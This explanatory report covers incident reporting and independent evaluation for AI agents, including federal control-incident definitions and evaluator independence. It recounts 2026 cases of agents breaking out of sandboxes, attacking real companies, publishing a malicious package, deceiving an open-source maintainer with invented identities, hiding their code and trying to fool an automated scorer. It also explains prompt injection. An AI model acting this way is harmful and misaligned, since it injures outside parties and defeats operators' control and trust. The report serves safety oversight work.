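# Incident reporting and independent evaluation for AI agent safety

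## What is an AI agent incident, and how does it differ from a cyberattack?

Incident reporting and independent evaluation are two ways of finding out whether AI agents stay within the limits people set for them. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to carry out a task. In an independent evaluation, someone outside the company that built the agent tests it. Incident reporting means that after something goes wrong, the people who ran the agent tell those it affected, an authority or the public what happened.

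*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, which have long had formal systems for collecting accounts of accidents and near misses so that investigators can find their causes. Such systems are only starting to form for AI agents, and the need for them became plain in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or tests, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga.

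### Agents, sandboxes and tests with safeguards off

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. With an agent, software acts on the model's output directly. Ezell and colleagues call this software "scaffolding". It assembles the model's inputs, puts its outputs into usable form and connects it to tools, which may include a browser, a coding environment or a bank account. The scaffolding gives the model a task and standing instructions. The model generates an action, the scaffolding executes it through a tool and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. Many models also write out their reasoning between steps. A transcript is the record of one run, including its actions and any reasoning the operator kept.

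An AI agent's mistakes can have real consequences because it acts through real tools. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made system changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable.

Containment is the set of technical limits meant to keep an agent's actions within the systems and task its operator gave it. Operators often run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that anything it deletes or breaks there affects nothing else. They can also restrict the agent to a short list of internet addresses or give it an account with very few permissions.

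Containment differs from the safeguards that shape how a model responds to a request. Developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, and many add misuse classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or outputs. They often switch some of these safeguards off during tests, because if a filter stops an agent's first step toward breaking into a network, testers can't tell whether the agent could have succeeded. Developers also need to know what someone could do with the agent after getting around the filter. A model still in training may also not have its final safeguards yet.

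Safety then depends almost entirely on containment. An agent with strong technical skills and few refusals runs for hours on a hard task, and only the sandbox separates it from everyone else's computers. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, has said that federal guidance from October 2026 is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

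### The federal definitions

That guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. CISA wrote it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service. "Super intelligence" (SI) in the title means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the new term in their documents, and for now it has the same legal meaning as "AI", according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note on the order.

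The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures define the task's limits or secure human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. If an operator asks an agent for a price, for example, a purchase can breach the limits even if the operator never wrote "do not buy anything". A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or everyday use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. How large an action must be to count as significant remains unsettled, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

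A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's blocked attempt to reach an outside server would seem to fit. So would an engineer's discovery that a sandbox had an open route to the internet for a month, even if no agent used it.

Neither of the agencies' definitions requires harm, unlike earlier ones. Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They draw on the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident as a hazard. If an agent leaves its sandbox and reaches an idle company server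 but does nothing there, it has caused a control incident but, at most, an OECD hazard. Giving a patient the wrong dose would be an OECD incident but not a control incident if the agent was doing exactly the job its operator set.

For tests, the agencies' definition has a practical advantage over one based on harm. Developers build sandboxes so that failures hurt nobody, and a count based on harm would therefore stay close to zero until a serious accident. But the agencies' definition depends heavily on what the operator intended, which outsiders cannot easily check. Laws that require companies to report incidents use their own definitions.

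### Why an injected prompt does not count

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The condition about adversarial sources excludes a large class of failures, including those caused by prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model treats them as part of its task. Ezell and colleagues describe how testers playing the attacker used such an email to extract sensitive user information through Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent without the user's knowledge. NIST, NSA and CISA regard actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to an intentionally backdoored model, which somebody has secretly altered to misbehave.

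The exclusion makes sense because it separates incidents by cause. An agent under prompt injection is following an attacker's instructions, and security teams already have methods for dealing with attackers. When there is no attacker, the cause must lie in the model, its training, its instructions or its surroundings, and other copies of the same model may do the same thing on a similar task. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review frames the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

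The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls the exclusion of injection attacks a blind spot. This is a fair complaint for a company that uses agents in its business, since an unauthorised payment costs the same whoever prompted it. Ezell and colleagues also include injection in their framework. They count the hostile text as a contextual factor and weak input screening as a system factor, and an investigator may need both to explain one leak. However, the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, and their scheme still treats an injection attack as a cybersecurity incident.

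Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose hidden text tells an agent to send a file to a stranger, and the agent also disables a monitor while doing so. The attacker instructed only the file transfer. Or suppose an honest website advises all visitors to install an update, and the agent installs it on a machine it should have left alone. Under the definition's wording, that action is uninstructed, because the website's owner is not an adversary and the operator did not tell the agent to install the update.

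### Source and target

The agencies compare their definition of an incident with the one in US cybersecurity law. The statute covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes information or an information system by exposing data, altering it or making it unavailable. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies and acceptable-use policies. According to the agencies, a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident.

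Earlier federal work had mostly treated AI as the target of an incident. SecurityWeek reported that a 2024 CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts concentrated on events that jeopardise an AI system or the systems and information connected with it. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026 by a NIST computer scientist, listed several roles for AI in an incident. AI could be the victim or target, or it could aid deception by helping an attacker write more convincing phishing messages or a defender run a decoy.

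A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being directed to. Other control incidents fall outside the cyber domain. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outside parties or makes financial transactions without authorisation.

A hypothetical case shows how the categories differ. A company runs a purchasing agent with a browser, supplier accounts and a payment card. A manager asks it for the price of 200 office chairs, and the next morning the finance department finds an order for them.

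| What the transcript and logs show | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the price and went on to order, paying with the card it held for approved purchases | Yes: nobody directed the order, and it went beyond the task | Probably not: the agent used only access it legitimately had |
| The card had a spending limit, so the agent approved the order with a colleague's password that it found in a shared folder | Yes | Yes: the agent used the approval system without authority |
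| A fraudulent supplier's page contained hidden text telling agents to order at once | No: an adversary instructed the action | Yes: the company's agent was the target |
| The finance department had set the agent to buy whenever the price fell below a threshold, and the manager had forgotten | No: the operator had directed it | No |

The "probably not" in the first row reflects the second half of the statute. If the company's acceptable-use policy forbids that account to buy without approval, the order violates the policy and arguably meets both definitions. The contrast between source and target helps an investigator decide where to look, but the two categories overlap. If the supplier's site had asked for a confirmation code that the agent could not obtain, the order would have failed and the company would have had a near miss. If the agent had bought one chair instead of 200, someone would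 have had to decide whether that was significant.

All four cases look identical to the finance department at first. Responders can distinguish them only by checking the transcript, the access logs and the agent's settings, so they have to preserve those records before they know which kind of event occurred. If it was an injection, the company blocks the page and looks for other victims of the same fraud. If the agent placed the order without being instructed to, the company has to find out what its other agents of the same type have been doing.

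Existing response manuals fit the second situation less well. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can act through several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

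### From event to lesson

An event teaches other people something only if it passes through several steps, and it can get stuck at any of them.

Operators first have to detect an incident. They may monitor the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They can also plant canaries, which are decoys that a contained agent should never reach and that set off an alarm on any contact. Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first, so the agencies want operators to have a channel for receiving reports. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. If so, the number of known incidents depends partly on how well developers look for them.

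Notification means telling an authority or an affected party. The owner of a compromised system needs technical details quickly to repair it, whereas an authority may want to compare cases across companies. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) use "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a designated government body, and "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

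Investigators reconstruct what the agent did and why. They need the transcript, the network logs, and a record of the actions that the controls rejected, since failed attempts show what the agent tried before it succeeded. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for these records, because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions. The agencies advise that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the one under investigation cross-check them.

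Public disclosure means publishing an account that anyone can read. If a company notifies a victim and a regulator without publishing an account, other developers with the same weakness learn nothing from the event.

Correction means closing the gap in the controls. The National Law Review summary mentions a useful check: replaying the recorded run against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, a careless fix could reinforce the behaviour or leave the agent misbehaving in ways that are harder to detect.

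The steps rarely happen in order. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, so the shutdown may have to be automatic and happen before anyone understands the event. Affected parties should hear about the incident long before the investigation ends. The agencies therefore treat reporting as ongoing throughout the process.

### Testing, investigating and auditing

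People outside a developer can do three kinds of work that public discussion often treats as one, partly because the same firms may offer all three. Each kind answers a different question, and the chair order illustrates the difference.

Testing takes place before an event. An evaluator might put the purchasing agent in a mock shop, give it 500 requests for prices and count how often it buys something. In a red-team test, the evaluator would try to make the agent or its controls fail. Either result applies to that agent, with those tools and settings, on similar tasks.

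An investigation explains one event that has already happened. For the chair order, the investigator reads the transcript and checks it against the supplier's records and the access logs. A thorough investigator may find a cause that affects thousands of other runs, but cannot tell from that investigation alone how often agents buy when asked only for a price.

An audit examines the developer or operator and its practices, such as whether the approval step in the company's policy exists in the software, whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends, and how long the company keeps transcripts. An auditor can check these things without running the agent. The October guidance advises organisations to have independent auditors and evaluators assess their control, monitoring and detection procedures. According to Arnold & Porter, audits are also among the voluntary commitments that six technology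 companies signed at the White House in September 2026. A company could pass such an audit and still run an agent that orders the chairs, because the auditor checked that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but nobody tested whether they are enough to control that agent.

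## What went wrong in 2026, and how did each failure come to light?

AI agents reached other people's systems in several ways in 2026. At OpenAI, agents broke out of a test environment isolated from the internet. At Anthropic, models ran in tests that were meant to be offline but were connected to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access, and some used it to target real people. Anthropic also let models use live websites in other tests, and one model sent the police a false tip about a murder.

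After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found three more. It found a fourth while preparing those records for outside investigators, and a wider search then turned up the false tip and other forms that its models had sent to government websites. The cases below are in roughly the order they became public.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the misuse classifiers it uses in its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

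From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get past the controls between the test environment and the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. The company found no effect on its own customers' data.

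Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages during the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the models were after the test's solutions. Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited.

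Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security team stopped it and published an account on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own alarm alerted it that agents were tampering with its internal systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

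That announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own systems. But Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and OpenAI connected the activity to that attack a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, which its technical report sets out in detail:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get internet access and failed.
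- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The new breakout began the next day.

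Under the federal definitions of October 2026, the failed attempt of 8 May looks like a near miss, and the events of 26 May look like a control incident. Nobody at OpenAI treated them that way at the time. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

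These weeks delayed the response, and the research model may also have learned during them to look for openings such as the unintended message channel and internet access. OpenAI notes that the model was in training while both were available, but the technical report does not establish that it learned this.

### Irregular's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It began the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts within hours and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three occurred in or around test environments run by Irregular, an outside contractor.

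The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, and neither company had noticed.

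Each of the models did something different with the connection:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company instead, in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning acknowledged that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
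- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package.
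- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three companies about the intrusions on 27 July. One company had not responded by the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

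The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. In that incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate, and disclosed the incident on 9 September. By then, Anthropic had run a first scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

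Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying Claude had believed what it was told about the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's written reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

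The July account of the Opus 4.7 case mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database. The September account added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, and Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened without it. But it does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target while the research model stopped. Even that stop may have been luck, because the research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in its transcript.

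OpenAI has also had an incident involving Irregular. According to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described this incident as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

In the last week of July, while Anthropic was searching its transcripts, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It ran agents based on seven models 122 times, asking them to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside the simulation. AISI had asked for the developers' misuse classifiers to be turned off and had given the agents access to the open internet, mainly so they could download tools.

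In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them to run harmful code.

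The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that some of the actions had limited real-world effects and that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented worse ones.

AISI discovered the problem itself, three days after the first unsanctioned action. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The alarm came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

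Unlike OpenAI's agents, which broke out, these agents did not try to leave the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI itself had opened their route to the outside world. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt contributed by leading the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had also never told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Classifying the case as a control incident therefore depends on the implicit limits included in the federal definition.

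AISI told GitHub before it published its account. The account was public by 9 September, when Anthropic referred to it in its own assessment.

### Forms on government websites

Anthropic first searched its transcripts of cyber tests, in which the models should have had no internet access. It later extended the search to tests and internal work in which Claude had permission to use real websites, and to less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and web addresses. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

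The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that had received a false tip from an AI model. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out an automated test in which it had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, according to Anderson's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the model wrote in the site's form that it might have information and remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

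The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so investigators never saw it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had found the submission on 28 September, according to a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

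Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, and the department did not process them. In one test, a model could not use the practice version of a government form it was supposed to complete, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not identified the agency involved, so the test may or may not be the source of the visa applications.

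News outlets disagree about when the applications arrived. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official for 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, an article in HuffPost's Greek edition, puts one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026. PJ Media's dates have the clearer source, but Anthropic's published account does not settle which version is right. The department heard about the first application after more than a year if PJ Media's dates are correct, or after about five months if HuffPost's are.

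In these cases, as at AISI, the people running the tests had allowed internet access. The damage was much smaller, but the models could cause it without hacking skills, using only a web browser and a form. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access in its cyber tests and some other high-risk tests. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has now done so for all internal evaluations.

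OpenAI's agents also used government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, an article in Russian. Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's site by agents that appeared connected to OpenAI. In Australia, an agent accessed the government's Medicare portal on 18 June, and notification followed on 10 September.

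### How long each step took

The table counts days from the first known action against an outside system. Where only a month or a latest possible date is known, the table gives a range covering every possible day. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | First action | Detection | Notification of those affected | Public disclosure | Days until detection | Days until notification |
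|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | At most 8 (Hugging Face); 11 (OpenAI) | 12 |
| Anthropic's first three cases at Irregular | April (earliest) | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 88–117 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 182–242 | 182–251 |
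| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication | By 9 September | 3 | 3–46 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | 10 September | Not established | Not established | 84 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 | 81 |
| State Department visa forms | August 2025 or May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October | About 13–14 months, or 4–5 months | 403–433, or 130–160 |

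Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the failures. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after its own alarm, and Anthropic began telling the companies in the Irregular cases three days after identifying the incidents. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days before Anthropic found it, and the Philadelphia police were told nine days later. A rule requiring developers to report within a day of discovery would have brought that notification forward by only about a week.

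Network monitoring detected incidents much faster than transcript review. AISI and OpenAI were monitoring their networks for unusual activity and detected their incidents after 3 and 11 days, respectively. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts, which took months. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because a false tip sent through a public form produces no suspicious network traffic. Detecting one would require monitoring the agent's actions.

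The starting date is also debatable. The table starts OpenAI's case on 8 July, when the chain of events leading to the attack began. But on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July attack. If the count starts on 26 May, 55 days passed before OpenAI and Hugging Face established that OpenAI's agents might be involved in an intrusion.

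### Who noticed

The finder is known for nine of these cases. The developer found six: Anthropic's four cases at Irregular, the police tip and the visa forms. Hugging Face, an affected party, found one; AISI, a tester, found another; and Transluce, an outside laboratory, found the attempted attack on the Department of Education. The press found none. The four Irregular cases had the same cause, and counting them as one lowers the developer's share to three of six.

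The six incidents that the developer itself discovered were all Anthropic's, and they came from one search that began only because another company had published its own failure. A developer that doesn't search won't have such cases to disclose, so the count reflects how hard each company looked as well as how often its agents misbehaved. Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered more than 141,000 runs and still missed the January incident.

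Those affected were poorly placed to notice the failures. Hugging Face has a security team and faced an attack by hundreds of agents over several days. The first companies Anthropic managed to reach in the Irregular cases had noticed nothing, and neither had the Philadelphia police. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn what its model had done until the July review.

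Outsiders added to what the developers had disclosed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, news reports on 9 September described independent investigators' finding that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 websites the company had not mentioned. Journalists did not discover the visa applications, but the New York Times was the first to report them, after Anthropic had chosen not to name the agencies.

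## Who should test whether an agent can be contained?

In 2026, a developer, a contractor and a government body each lost control of a test. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The contractor was Irregular, which Anthropic had hired, and the government body was AISI. These three types of tester differ in how much they know about the agent they are testing and in how free they are to report a bad result.

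That freedom depends on who pays the evaluator, what other business it has with the developer, who sets the scope of its work and who decides what it publishes. An evaluator can be free in one of these respects but not another. For example, a charity that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish. None of these four factors shows how skilled the evaluator is, which matters just as much.

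### The developer's own staff

Employees can test an agent at every stage of its training, with access to the full model, the source code and the people who built it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise on the safety of the most advanced models sits inside the companies that build them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, with third parties confirming the results and adding expertise where appropriate. A sandbox also needs checking every time somebody changes it, which is easier for staff because they are there every day.

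In-house testers, however, are not independent by any of the four measures. Their employer pays them, sets their tasks and decides what to tell the public, and a bad result can delay a product their colleagues have spent months on. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an alert did not justify stopping a test. That may have been an honest misjudgement, but nobody outside the company could question it.

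Staff may also find it risky to raise concerns outside the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

### Paid contractors

A specialist firm can build test environments that would be expensive for each developer to build alone, and it can use what it learns from one client in its work for the next. The staff of one such firm, Irregular, have no product launch to protect. The Tel Aviv company counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients and raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

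But their employer's income does depend on the developers. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so losing one as a client would hurt an auditor's income.

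A developer that hires an evaluator also shapes the contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The developer may regard some of the information readers need to judge the risk as confidential.

### Non-profits

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Some of its work is directly relevant to containment. In early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same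 at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

A non-profit evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

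These ties can affect what an evaluator writes. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and say they removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they also told readers that their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Although METR took no money for this work, it still had to consider whether it would be invited again.

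Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that time, but then got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

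A small organisation can publish its own account. SecureBio releases its report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also issues corrections when it finds errors.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, so neither depends on developers for business. Governments can also test against classified information, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do. Nine countries and the European Union share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which issued best-practice guidance in July.

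Yet these institutes mostly need permission to test models. The June order made early access voluntary and did not authorise compulsory licensing, as ComplexDiscovery explains. Governments can also block early access. The Trump administration barred US companies from giving AISI early access to their models until 11 October, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

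Governments may also withhold information about their testing. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to release the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced models. Even if no company can influence an evaluator, the public learns little when a ministry withholds the results. Governments also have roles besides testing. In June, officials told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime without defined standards. A tester whose colleagues decide on releases also faces pressure, though not commercial pressure.

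The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more open, and it published an account of its own failure. It has also been modest about what its work can prove, judging in older guidance that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes. Either a company or a non-profit can do this, so embedding does not determine who pays the evaluators.

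The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for having evaluators inside the company. An unreleased research model was behind most of the attack, so a test before public release would not have covered that model. An evaluator inside the company might have heard about the warning signs in May.

Embedding evaluators would make them dependent on the developer, since they would spend months beside the people they assess and need the developer's permission to enter the building. The companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the parties had discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees observe embedded teams as they work. An engineer with doubts about a sandbox may speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is listening.

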